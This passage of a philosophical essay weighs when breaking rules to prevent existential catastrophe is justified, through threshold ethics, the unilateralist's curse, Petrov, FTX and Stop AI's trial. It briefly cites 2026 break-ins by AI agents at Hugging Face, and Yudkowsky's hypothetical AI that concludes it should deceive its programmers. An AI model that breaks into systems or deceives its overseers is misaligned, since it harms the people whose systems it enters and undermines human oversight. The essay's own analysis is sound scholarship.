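Alexander raises a more awkward puzzle. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and a bomb threatens 999 people. An official can save them only by killing an innocent person, which she may not yet do. If she lures one more person into the building, the threshold is met and she may kill. Nobody thinks she could justify a killing by first putting somebody else in danger. Moore could reply that people she endangered for this purpose don't count towards the threshold. That seems right, but then the threshold depends on how the danger arose as well as on its size.

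The theory also needs a rule for cases above the threshold. Suppose that killing one person would save a million, and that killing a second would save two more. If only consequences matter above the threshold, the official should kill both. Johnson, in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, holds that the constraint still applies at the threshold. On that view, the second killing needs its own justification, and saving two lives is far from enough to justify it.

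If each killing must save at least a million lives, then saving the eight billion people now alive could justify at most 8,000 killings. Häggström's president could not attack Germany even if he were certain to save everyone, because 84 million deaths would require saving 84 trillion lives. This limit is much stricter than the president's own arithmetic implied, but if the catastrophe is truly certain, it is almost as hard to accept as absolutism, since the Germans would die anyway. If he counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives in full, the limit rises to ten billion killings, which is more than the number of people alive, so even a million-to-one constraint would protect no one.

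Such a rule also starts to look like a form of consequentialism that counts one killing as a million deaths. A threshold deontologist can answer that the ratio exists because of what the killer does to the victim. This explains the rule differently, but the verdicts will be the same in many cases.

### A 1% chance of saving everyone

Nobody who fears an existential catastrophe can be certain that killing someone would prevent it, though most arguments about thresholds assume that the killing will work. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves a million lives, and that killing the biologist has a 1% chance of saving eight billion. Whether that chance meets the threshold depends on how one reads the rule.

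If the threshold applies to expected lives, the killing is permitted, because one per cent of eight billion is 80 million, or eighty times the threshold. If the rescue has to be nearly certain, say at least 95% likely, the killing is forbidden. The table compares this case with three others.

| Chance that the killing works | Lives it would save | Expected lives saved | Allowed if expected lives count? | Allowed if rescue must be 95% likely? |
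|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 million | 1.98 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 800,000 | No | No |
| 1 in a billion | 10¹⁶ future lives | 10 million | Yes | No |

Counting expected lives gives people very little protection. When eight billion lives are at stake, any chance above one in 8,000 of saving them would justify killing an innocent woman. At a chance of 1%, the killing would be justified even though 99 times out of 100 she would die and nobody would be saved. The answer also changes from yes to no between 1% and one in 10,000, and any such estimate could easily be off by more than that.

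Requiring near-certainty respects the victim more, but it also has a strange result. Suppose that killing any one of 500 innocent people has an independent 1% chance of preventing extinction. Each killing alone falls far short of the required 95%, but killing all 500 has a 99.3% chance of working, and 500 victims would require only 500 million lives saved. The rule therefore permits killing all 500 even though it forbids killing any one of them alone. One could avoid this by judging each killing separately, since each victim has her own claim not to die for a 1% chance. But then one must let everyone die, including the 500, even though killing them would almost certainly have saved the rest of humanity.

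Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a similar puzzle in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may intend to kill them, or he may not know that anyone is below. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent but allows killing attackers has to decide how sure a rescuer must be that the skier is guilty before shooting him.

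*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three answers to how sure a rescuer must be that a skier is a murderer before shooting him. If any chance of innocence rules out the shot, the same reasoning would prevent courts from punishing anyone. If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. The third answer is to set a limit, such as being at least 95% sure that the skier is a murderer. But if there are two skiers on different slopes and the rescuer is 96% sure about each, she may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 8%, which is more than the 5% the limit allows.

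The reply about separate claims works better here. Neither skier's claim against being shot becomes stronger because of what happens on another slope. Courts already accept this reasoning, even though convicting 1,000 defendants with exactly 95% certainty about each would mean convicting about fifty innocent people. A person can believe in moral constraints and still accept some risk of breaking them, but calling the constraints absolute doesn't determine how much risk is too much.

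Both readings of the threshold have problems, but requiring near-certainty seems to fit the purpose of a constraint better. If a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe were enough to justify killing, the rule would not protect people from anyone with a theory about how killing them might save the world. The drawback of requiring near-certainty is that the exception will hardly ever apply to a real existential risk, because hardly anyone will know that a killing would prevent it.

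### Who can claim the exception

Exceptions to the rule against killing have a high threshold because the harm to the person killed is so grave. Less serious harms are easier to justify. For example, a health department can quarantine travellers who have only a small chance of carrying a deadly disease, because two weeks in a hotel is much less serious than death. Lying to the public about a danger is harder to justify than the quarantine example might suggest, because it wrongs everyone who relies on the lie and leaves them less able to judge what the government does next.

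A scientist who embarrasses her profession by predicting extinction doesn't need a catastrophe exception. Her colleagues have no right to a moderate tone from her, so a blunt speech doesn't have to save a million lives to be justified. Even if respectability is a limit, it need not hold until the stakes are high enough to override the rule against killing.

Lawful procedure matters more, because ignoring it can wrong the people entitled to decide. But that wrong is usually much smaller than killing them would be. The case for following procedure depends largely on fairness and on what happens when officials stop obeying it, and counting the lives saved per victim measures neither. Bypassing a vote without hurting anyone may be easier to justify than killing with a parliament's approval, but it may be harder to justify if the precedent helps a future dictator.

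A justification for harming somebody also does not establish who may order it. If Walzer is right, Britain was justified in bombing German cities in 1941. But if its air commanders had done so against the Cabinet's orders, they would have needed a further argument for making that decision themselves. Whether a court should accept a legal defence of necessity would have been another question.

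## Acting alone on one's own judgment

An air commander who bombed a German city in 1941 against the Cabinet's orders would have been trusting his own view of the war over everyone else's. He might have been right. But even if preventing an existential catastrophe justifies breaking ordinary limits, someone has to decide when to break them, and that person can be mistaken. When many people are each free to act, their mistakes don't cancel out, because ten people who correctly do nothing can't undo what an eleventh mistakenly does.

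### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He means well, but he happens to have the group's most favourable estimate of the value of publishing, and that estimate decides what happens to everybody.

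A simple model can be used to estimate how likely it is that somebody takes a harmful action. Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. Each person who could take it estimates its value with an independent random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each person therefore has a 16% chance of overestimating the value by enough to act. The chance that all *N* people refrain is 0.841^*N*, so the chance that somebody acts is 58% with five people and 82% with ten. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes an action of value *V* is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

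The table gives this chance for more harmful actions too.

| People able to act | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |

People are less likely to misjudge a very harmful action than a slightly harmful one, but if enough people are able to take it, somebody probably will misjudge it. If a new technique lets a hundred laboratories do what only five could do before, the chance that at least one takes an action of value −2 rises from 11% to 90%, even though the laboratories are as careful as before.

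Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the average estimate is correct, but the person with the highest estimate determines what happens. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overrated the prize. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other settlers could have released rabbits but hadn't.

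In the model, people make their mistakes independently. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong action would stay at 16%. The curse should therefore be weaker in a close community whose members read the same papers, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

Someone who knows about the curse can allow for it. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* gives the example of three scientists who must each decide whether to publish a paper that is as likely to be good as harmful. Each scientist's impression of the paper is right 75% of the time. If one has a favourable impression and the other two don't, the chance that the paper is good is only 25%, so she should not publish. But if all three reason this way and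 never publish, she can't infer anything about the others' impressions from their decisions, and she should go back to trusting her own impression.

The essay's solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. With fifteen scientists, the right rate is about 15%. A harmful paper would then appear 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions, but a good paper would go unpublished 18% of the time. Asking the others works far better, since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

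### Conformity and its limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people acting for the common good should reduce how often they act alone by enough to cancel the curse. They can do this by sharing information, by discounting their own estimates, or by letting a group or institution decide even if they still disagree with it. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of a wrong action in the first example returns to 16%, however large the group is. A majority vote among five people would approve the action only 3% of the time. American microbiologists followed the principle in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

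A vote works well only if the voters' mistakes partly cancel out. If they share an error, the group may need a member who acts without its approval. Suppose five people are considering an action with a true value of +1, but a false assumption they all share lowers each person's estimate by 2. A majority will approve the action only 3% of the time, but if each person is free to act alone, there is a 58% chance that someone will take it.

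*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people hardly need more encouragement to conform, because friends, employers and governments already pressure them to. Its examples of dissenters who did a great deal of good include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who got doctors to wash their hands. In the smoke-filled room experiment, students ignored a possible fire because others looked calm, which also suggests that people defer too much.

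Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might have made history worse. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed it, he probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam, since most officials with access to them presumably opposed a leak. They reply that people may remember only the mavericks who succeeded, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders. The second reply makes the principle too easy to satisfy, because a leaker who may choose the voters can nearly always find some who agree with him.

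A better reply is that Tubman's opponents rejected her aim, since they denied that enslaved people had a right to be free, whereas the model assumes that everyone wants the common good. Her example is a good reason not to defer to a majority that disregards the victims, but a weaker reason for a biologist to overrule colleagues who are equally committed to preventing a pandemic. Another good reply is that the historical record can't include a lone act that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to record it, so past cases provide little evidence about such acts.

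Groups can also fail by blocking actions they should take. If any one of five people can block an action whose true value is +1, each will wrongly block it 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, and their main example is the veto that each permanent member of the UN Security Council holds. A safeguard that required every government to consent before anyone deflected an asteroid would be very dangerous, because one mistaken government could prevent the deflection.

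How much an individual needs to worry about the curse depends on what happens after she acts. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, where no later check is likely to catch the mistake. Existential risks often involve all three.

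### Distrusting one's own reasons

People who want to break a rule for the common good may be worse judges than the model assumes. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". Someone with this tendency can't detect it by examining her motives, because they seem good to her. So her feeling that everyone would be better off if she cheated her way to power is poor evidence that they would be. She does better to adopt a rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe.

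Yudkowsky still thinks that results are what ultimately matter. He defends the rule because he thinks people who follow it will do less harm, and he wouldn't require it of a mind without the bias. When a philosopher asks whether to kill one person if this is certain to save five, Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human can be that certain. But he admits that this reply seems to him like a dodge, because people sometimes have to make such choices.

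Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) adds that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the planner never considered. A liar, for example, has to guard against every fact that might expose the lie. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems right, because it is more likely that you have made a mistake than that it is right. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an unfinished AI that shuts itself down if it concludes that it should deceive its programmers. It does so without recalculating, because whatever corrupted the first calculation could corrupt the second.

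The philosopher R. M. Hare developed a related theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned to feel strongly about, such as not lying. At the critical level, they work out which principles are worth having and what to do when principles conflict. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no human weaknesses could do all its moral thinking at the critical level. Humans are short of time and tend to favour themselves, so Hare thought they should usually stay at the intuitive level and do their critical thinking when they are calm.

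Bernard Williams objected that people can't sincerely hold a principle they regard as a useful device. But a recovering alcoholic can firmly refuse a single drink while knowing that it would probably do no harm. Hare's approach has a more practical problem. He calls for critical thinking when principles conflict, and anyone who believes that only a crime can save the world will say that her principles conflict. Someone following Yudkowsky's injunctions avoids this problem by treating that conclusion itself as a warning.

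Yudkowsky doesn't measure how often people deceive themselves in this way, and his evolutionary argument best fits acts that bring power or money. A saboteur who expects to die in prison has less to gain, though she may still want to be a hero. People also have selfish reasons to conclude that they needn't do anything, so a person who distrusts her own motives should distrust that conclusion too.

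Toby Ord gives similar advice in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, but presents it as practical guidance for people who want to help. He tells them not to take irreversible actions unilaterally, because some measures against existential risk may themselves be dangerous and the most optimistic person's estimate shouldn't settle the matter. He also tells them not to be fanatical, meaning that they shouldn't treat their cause as the only one that matters or badger people who work on others. Philosophers use "fanaticism" differently, for a view about tiny probabilities. Ord also warns that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, and that one person without integrity could discredit the whole effort. He discussed the perils of maximising in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

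### A rule that could cost everything

The philosopher J. G. Fichte is supposed to have said that he would not break his word even to save humanity. If a rule has no exceptions, it seems there must be some possible case in which keeping it lets everyone die. Why not keep the rule in general, but break it when the calculation favours doing so even after allowing for one's own bias?

Allowing for bias doesn't restrain anyone much when the stakes are this high. Suppose a woman is sure that sabotaging a laboratory would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. She reads Yudkowsky and lowers her estimate of the chance that she is right to 1%. Her plan still seems to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 800,000 people now alive. By that calculation, she should still go ahead even if she is in fact wrong and the sabotage would make no difference to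 the risk.

Her sabotage would do more expected harm than good if, when she is mistaken, it raises the chance of extinction by even a little over 0.01 points, because she is 99 times as likely to be mistaken as right. Serious crimes could easily do this much harm by discrediting everyone else who warns of the danger or by making governments and scientists less willing to cooperate. A small lie or a trespass might not, so for someone who cares only about results, the case for an unbreakable rule against fraud and violence is much stronger than the case for one against lesser wrongs.

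An unbreakable rule also lets other people rely on whoever keeps it. If a scientist would lie whenever she thought the world was at stake, a minister who knows this can't trust her when she warns of a catastrophe.

Following a rule could still lead to a worse outcome than breaking it, and *Ethical Injunctions* describes a case that may come close. In 1944 Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for nuclear research. A watchman found them, believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Just before telling this story, Yudkowsky gives a rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you as his example of an injunction, yet he writes that he can't say a word against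 what Haukelid did. He also thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, and he doubts that he can endorse any injunction for every possible state of knowledge.

But Haukelid wasn't acting on his judgment alone, because his superiors in London had approved the attack. Someone can treat a rule as unbreakable when deciding alone and still let other people check whether a case is exceptional. If there is no time for that, following the rule might allow a catastrophe. She accepts this risk because she thinks a policy of trusting herself would be more likely to lead to one. Yudkowsky's more recent *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) denies that the rule carries this risk in the case of AI, because abandoning one's morals wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. That is a claim about what works, and it could be false of some other danger.

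### Szilard and the fission papers

Early in 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had already thought of the nuclear chain reaction and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, somebody could build a bomb, perhaps in Germany. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about withholding such results, and he persuaded Enrico Fermi and other colleagues in New York to delay their own papers. Joliot-Curie's team published in March that fission did release neutrons, and in April estimated the number at more than three per split. Within days, the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

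Secrecy could last only if every laboratory agreed to it. Joliot-Curie valued open science and expected others to publish soon, so his decision to publish was not reckless. Szilard withheld his own results and tried to persuade other physicists to do the same, which is roughly what the principle of conformity recommends. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when an American committee began to review sensitive papers before publication. Physicists then withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on scarce heavy water.

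It is unclear whether this secrecy kept the bomb from Hitler, because the German programme was small and had other problems, and historians disagree about how much the graphite mistake mattered. The secrecy also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he told Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

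Fear of a German bomb also led physicists to start work on one themselves. In August 1939 Szilard helped draft Einstein's letter urging President Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, at first told nobody about his own results but spoke up once the war began. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, though a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls probably did more to start it. Rotblat later left the American project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. He couldn't have known this in 1939, and by the time he left, he couldn't undo his work.

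### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command. Instead he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

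Petrov, the most popular example of someone who saved the world by departing from procedure, did so by withholding a warning that might have led to an irreversible act. If he had been wrong, ground radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later, and Soviet submarines could still have retaliated. If he had passed on a false warning and his leaders had believed it and launched, nobody could have recalled the missiles. In effect, he used a veto. When many people can each veto an action, it happens too rarely, but a system for starting a nuclear war should err in that direction. So his example supports a rule that anyone may stop an irreversible act, but not that anyone may commit one on their own authority.

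His decision was riskier than it looks in hindsight. He later said that he had never been sure the warning was false and had put the odds at about even, so he told his superiors something he didn't know to be true. He may also have prevented less than people now assume. Nobody can say how likely a launch was, because other officers would have examined the warning and Soviet leaders might well have waited for radar to confirm it.

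### The FTX fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, an exchange where people bought and stored cryptocurrency. He was a prominent effective altruist who said he meant to give his fortune away, and FTX's charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million, much of it for work on AI and pandemics. He had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use FTX customers' money. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

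At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into his utilitarianism. She also said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. If heads made it 2.1 times as good, ten flips would raise the expected value of the world by 63%, but the chance that anything survived would be about one in a thousand. A person who reasons like this will keep taking risks with other people's money until they lose it.

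FTX's collapse confirmed Ord's warning about integrity. The Future Fund's staff resigned, charities lost grants they were counting on, and critics cited the fraud as evidence against effective altruism. But the case doesn't prove that concern for humanity's future caused the crime. Bankman-Fried also enjoyed fame and political influence, and plenty of people commit fraud without any moral theory. On Yudkowsky's account, Bankman-Fried's sincerity may not matter, because a person whose judgment is corrupt can sincerely believe that he is serving others.

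Bankman-Fried might have escaped detection if cryptocurrency prices had risen in time, although his plan seemed bound to fail after the collapse. Most customers eventually recovered the November 2022 dollar value of their accounts through the bankruptcy, with interest, partly because FTX's other investments had gained value. Someone who judged the fraud only by its results would have to judge it less harshly because of the repayment. But the customers had lost the use of their money for years, and he had never asked whether they were willing to risk it.

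## Lawbreaking and violence by private people

Unlike Bankman-Fried, who had to hide his crime to continue it, protesters who break the law usually want everyone to notice. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that believes AI will probably cause human extinction, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, was willing to accept the consequences.

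### Civil and uncivil disobedience

Rawls gave the best-known account of such protests in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who commit it accept arrest and punishment, which shows the majority that they are sincere and respect the law in general. Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified in a nearly just society on three conditions. The injustice must be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. The protesters must normally have tried lawful appeals to the majority first. And if several groups have equally good grounds for protest, they must limit their protests so that the combined effect doesn't destroy respect for the law.

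Kaufmyn's sit-in fits the definition fairly well, but the first condition is a problem for her. Rawls wanted to limit civil disobedience mostly to violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, because everyone can see those violations. He thought people should usually leave economic policy to ordinary politics, since it is hard to tell whether a policy is unjust. The danger from AI is at least as hard to judge as the justice of a tax policy.

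Martin Luther King had less patience with lawful appeals. In April 1963 eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, called the demonstrations there unwise and untimely. King replied from jail that the white moderate was "more devoted to 'order' than to justice". He argued that the protesters had exposed tension that already existed in the city, and that Black Americans who were told to wait had nearly always waited in vain. He still accepted limits. A campaign had to establish the facts, try to negotiate and prepare its members before taking direct action, and members who broke the law had to do so openly and accept the penalty.

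King's reply works well against people who object only that a protest is embarrassing or badly timed. A moderate who agrees that everyone may soon die should be able to say when the right time would be. His argument about unjust laws is harder to apply. He called a law unjust if a majority imposed it on a minority that had no say in making it, and Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting. Kaufmyn can vote, and trespass law also protects her home. King, who had marched without a permit, also said that a fair permit rule becomes unjust when officials use it to preserve segregation. Stop AI could similarly say that trespass law becomes unjust when it protects a company that endangers everyone, but that is true only if the company does endanger everyone.

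The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's definition leaves out too much. People who hid fugitives from slavery acted in secret, tried to escape punishment, and weren't trying to persuade anybody. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she calls lawbreaking *uncivil* if it is covert, evasive, offensive or violent, and argues that it can be justified and is sometimes a duty. She argues that the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue people in peril, can also require people to resist. She adds that resisters must still respect other people's interests, including their lives and safety.

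The duty of rescue applies most directly to existential risk, because it requires only that somebody is in danger. A passer-by may smash a car window to save a child from the heat without announcing it first, but he can see the child, whereas a saboteur who secretly disables a laboratory relies on a forecast. Her secrecy also prevents anyone from pointing out a mistake before she acts. People who hid fugitives needed secrecy to protect them, but people who warn of extinction mostly want the public to know about the danger. Delmas's argument therefore supports leaking a suppressed safety report more than it supports destroying equipment.

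### When the wrong is a risk

Endangering people can be an injustice even if no one is hurt. Playing Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs the stranger whether or not the gun fires. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared AI development to this, and Morgan (2026) quotes him saying that governments that allow it are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". David Krueger told Kaufmyn's supporters that AI companies had put a gun to everyone's head.

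If the comparison is accurate, Rawls's first condition is easy to meet. A one-in-six chance of killing eight billion people means 1.3 billion expected deaths, and hardly any of those people have agreed to the risk. But the chance of extinction can't be counted the way the chambers of a revolver can. If it were one in ten million, the expected toll would be 800, and the companies would look more like other industries whose dangers governments regulate but allow. The injustice that Stop AI sees is clear only to people who accept something like its estimate, whereas nobody in Birmingham disputed that the lunch counters were segregated.

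Protesters can partly avoid this difficulty by choosing demands that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both support independent safety tests, while Stop AI's permanent global ban makes sense mainly to those with high estimates. Requiring complete clarity would also be unreasonable, because by the time an extinction is obvious, it may be too late to prevent. How much clarity protesters need should depend on what they do. A reasonable fear may be enough to justify a sit-in, since a mistaken one disrupts a company for a few hours and causes some embarrassment, but destroying a laboratory requires much better evidence.

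### The necessity defence

In Rawls's account of civil disobedience, the protester accepts her punishment, but Kaufmyn asked the jury to find that she had committed no crime. Stop AI had announced this argument before an earlier trial date for two other members. It called their actions justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

The defence of necessity covers people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. US federal courts generally require that the defendant chose the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that she reasonably expected her act to prevent it directly, and that she had no lawful alternative.

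In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to protest against something else. About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, splashed simulated blood around and chanted against American spending in El Salvador. The court reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as the harm to be prevented, and that obstructing a tax office would not stop the killing in El Salvador unless somebody else then changed the policy. It also said that protesters always have a lawful alternative, because they can petition Congress.

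The second reason is good, because a protest works only by persuading or pressuring people, while the cabin protects the hiker whatever anyone else thinks. The third is weaker, because it counts a petition as an alternative even if the petition has no chance of success. By that reasoning, someone who could stop an asteroid by breaking into a rocket base would have to write to her representative instead.

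Kaufmyn's protest was also indirect, but she was tried in a California court, where *Schoon* isn't binding. To use the necessity defense in California, defendants must prove, among other things, that they acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and held a belief that a reasonable person would have shared. The court quashed her lawyer's subpoena of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but Stuart Russell testified for her. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports that the jury rejected her necessity argument and convicted her in June 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the jury found her guilty on all four charges, though her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of them on free-speech grounds. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which meant serving seven.

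The jurors may have doubted that the danger was real, that it was imminent, or that a padlock would help. The last was the easiest to doubt, since the chain soon came off and OpenAI kept building models. Kaufmyn also weakened her claim that she had no alternative when she said, after the sentencing, that Stop AI was turning to the politicians in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

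In November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that summer's break-ins by AI agents at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The lawsuit will make it harder for a protester who blocks a door today to claim that she has no lawful alternative. But Kaufmyn acted 17 months before the first of those break-ins, and a lawsuit might take too long to prevent the harm.

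Climate protesters have had little more success in court when they argue that their lawbreaking was justified. In 2016 a judge in Washington state let five activists tell a jury why they had blocked an oil train, then told the jury not to consider necessity. Two years later a Massachusetts judge accepted the necessity defence from thirteen pipeline protesters, but prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions. In England, a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists in 2008 after they argued that they had damaged a power station's chimney to protect other property from climate change. English judges have since restricted such arguments. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that defendants who claim that an owner would have consented to the damage can't rely on the importance of their cause. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), a judge ruled out the consent defence and a proportionality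 defence before the 2026 trial of two of its supporters for spraying an Oxford University building with orange paint. Both supporters received suspended sentences.

Defendants in California may still have a narrower defence. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes a defendant who had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his planned trespass was lawful. The court rejected his necessity defence but held that he should have been allowed to argue that he had honestly misunderstood the law. That argument is available only for crimes that require a specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which is one of Kaufmyn's charges. It would excuse the defendant's mistake without accepting that he was right to trespass.

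If courts acquitted everyone who sincerely believed they were preventing a catastrophe, opponents of abortion could blockade clinics on the same grounds, and courts would have to judge government policy in every such trial. A court can therefore reasonably refuse to acquit even someone who was morally justified. Rawls and King expected protesters to be punished, and a judge can still recognise a protester's motives by giving a lighter sentence.

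### What protest achieves

Even a justified protest may fail or make things worse. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 with aims such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation, because peaceful campaigns attracted far more people, and large, varied crowds made soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

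Movements choose their own methods, and they may turn to violence where a regime is too brutal for anything else to work. That would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for the type of regime, but no control removes this problem completely. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth later estimated that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones.

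Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed King's assassination in April 1968, because rain keeps people indoors but shouldn't otherwise affect how they vote months later. He concluded that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. The wide range shows how uncertain this estimate is. Violence also doesn't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riots.

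Experiments can isolate the effect of protest tactics on support for a movement. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments with a total of 3,399 participants, who learned about protests for causes such as animal rights and Black Lives Matter. Highly disruptive or harmful tactics reduced support for the movement because participants thought the protesters were immoral and identified with them less. The dilemma is that such tactics are also good at attracting attention.

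But a movement usually contains several groups. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two experiments, with 2,772 participants, on the radical flank effect, which is the influence of a movement's extremists on support for its moderates. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since extremists can damage their own reputation while improving the moderates'.

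Climate protests provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the rise. In Germany, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared people interviewed shortly before and shortly after climate protests, using 24,535 responses. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards, and they found no significant fall in any group. Disruption therefore seems less harmful than its critics suppose, but a small rise in concern does not mean that new laws will follow.

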